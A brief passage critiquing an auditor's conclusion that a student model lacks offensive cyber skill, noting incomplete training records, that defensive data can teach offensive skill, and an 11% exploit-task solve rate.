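The auditor can't know that the records are complete, so the claim that the student was trained only on defensive data is a guess. Even if it were true, it would not support the conclusion that the student lacks offensive skill, because defensive data can teach offensive skill. The student also already solves 11% of the exploit tasks.
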